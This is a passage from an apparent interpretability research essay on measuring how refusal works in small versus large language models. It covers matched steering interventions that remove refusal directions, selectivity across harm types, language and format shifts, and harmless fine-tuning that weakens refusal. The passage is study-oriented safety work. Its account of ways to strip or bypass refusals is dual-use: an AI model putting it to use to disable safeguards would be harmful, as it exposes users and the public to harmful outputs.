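| Sensitivity to harm | One model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, rather than refusing more readily |
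| Response to a matched intervention | Refusal depends on different internal signals, or has a wider margin in one model |
| Selectivity across types of harm | One model has more separate mechanisms for different types of refusal |
| Stability across formats and languages | One model's refusals depend more on ordinary chat or on English |
| Stability after harmless fine-tuning | Unrelated training weakens refusal more easily in one model |

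*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, describes two possible causes of a low sensitivity score. The encoding may stop the model from recognising harm, in which case more or better safety data could help. Or the model may recognise the harm and fail to act on it, so the link between recognition and refusal needs repair. The researchers tried to distinguish these cases with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe was not reliable enough.

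A more accurate probe would not show whether the model uses the signal it detects. Of the methods Kazei compared for finding a refusal direction, one probe separated refusals from other answers as well as any, but its direction had the least effect on behaviour. Researchers have to change the signal to find out whether the model uses it.

Interventions are hard to match across model sizes because the same numerical strength can affect models differently. One solution is to increase the strength gradually in each model and compare side effects at the point where each has lost the same share of the targeted refusals. Each model should also get the same number of attempts with the same methods, along with random directions as a control. In García-Ferrero and colleagues' study, two vectors left the large model refusing about 33% and 34% of political questions, and 81% and 84% of harmful requests.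 Plotting both refusal rates across the full range of strengths for all three models would show whether the small ones are really less selective.

To test selectivity, researchers could remove refusals for one type of harm, such as fraud, and measure refusals for others, such as violence or privacy violations. They could also measure how much the directions for two types overlap. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity $c$, each one splits into a shared part and a part of its own, with lengths

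$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \qquad \text{own} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared safety refusals with refusals due to missing knowledge in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found shared parts of 0.92 to 0.95 and separate parts of 0.32 to 0.39. If small models merge types of refusal that large ones separate, the shared part should shrink as models grow. Measuring the shared part in one model family from 1 to 70 billion parameters would test García-Ferrero and colleagues' explanation much more directly than safety scores can.

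Safety tests that vary the format or language also need to check ability. If a small model stops refusing in Arabic, its refusals may depend on English wording, or it may not understand the request. Asking it harmless questions of similar difficulty in Arabic would help separate these explanations. Tests involving tools need the same check, since a model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it can't write a valid command.

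For fine-tuning, both models should be trained on the same harmless examples and tested for refusal at several points during training. Larger models often learn more from each example, so comparing the models after a fixed number of examples could make the larger model's refusals look more fragile. Comparing them when they have improved equally on the new task would reduce this problem. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which studies harmful fine-tuning of code-writing models, tracks behaviour together with changes in neurons, activations and the probability of refusal at each token. Internal measurements can reveal changes that safety scores miss, but they can't establish that the model's replies are safe.

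*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic explanation without first finding that explanation, and demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models. If applied to refusal, the algorithm could help researchers identify which pairs of small and large models to study more closely.
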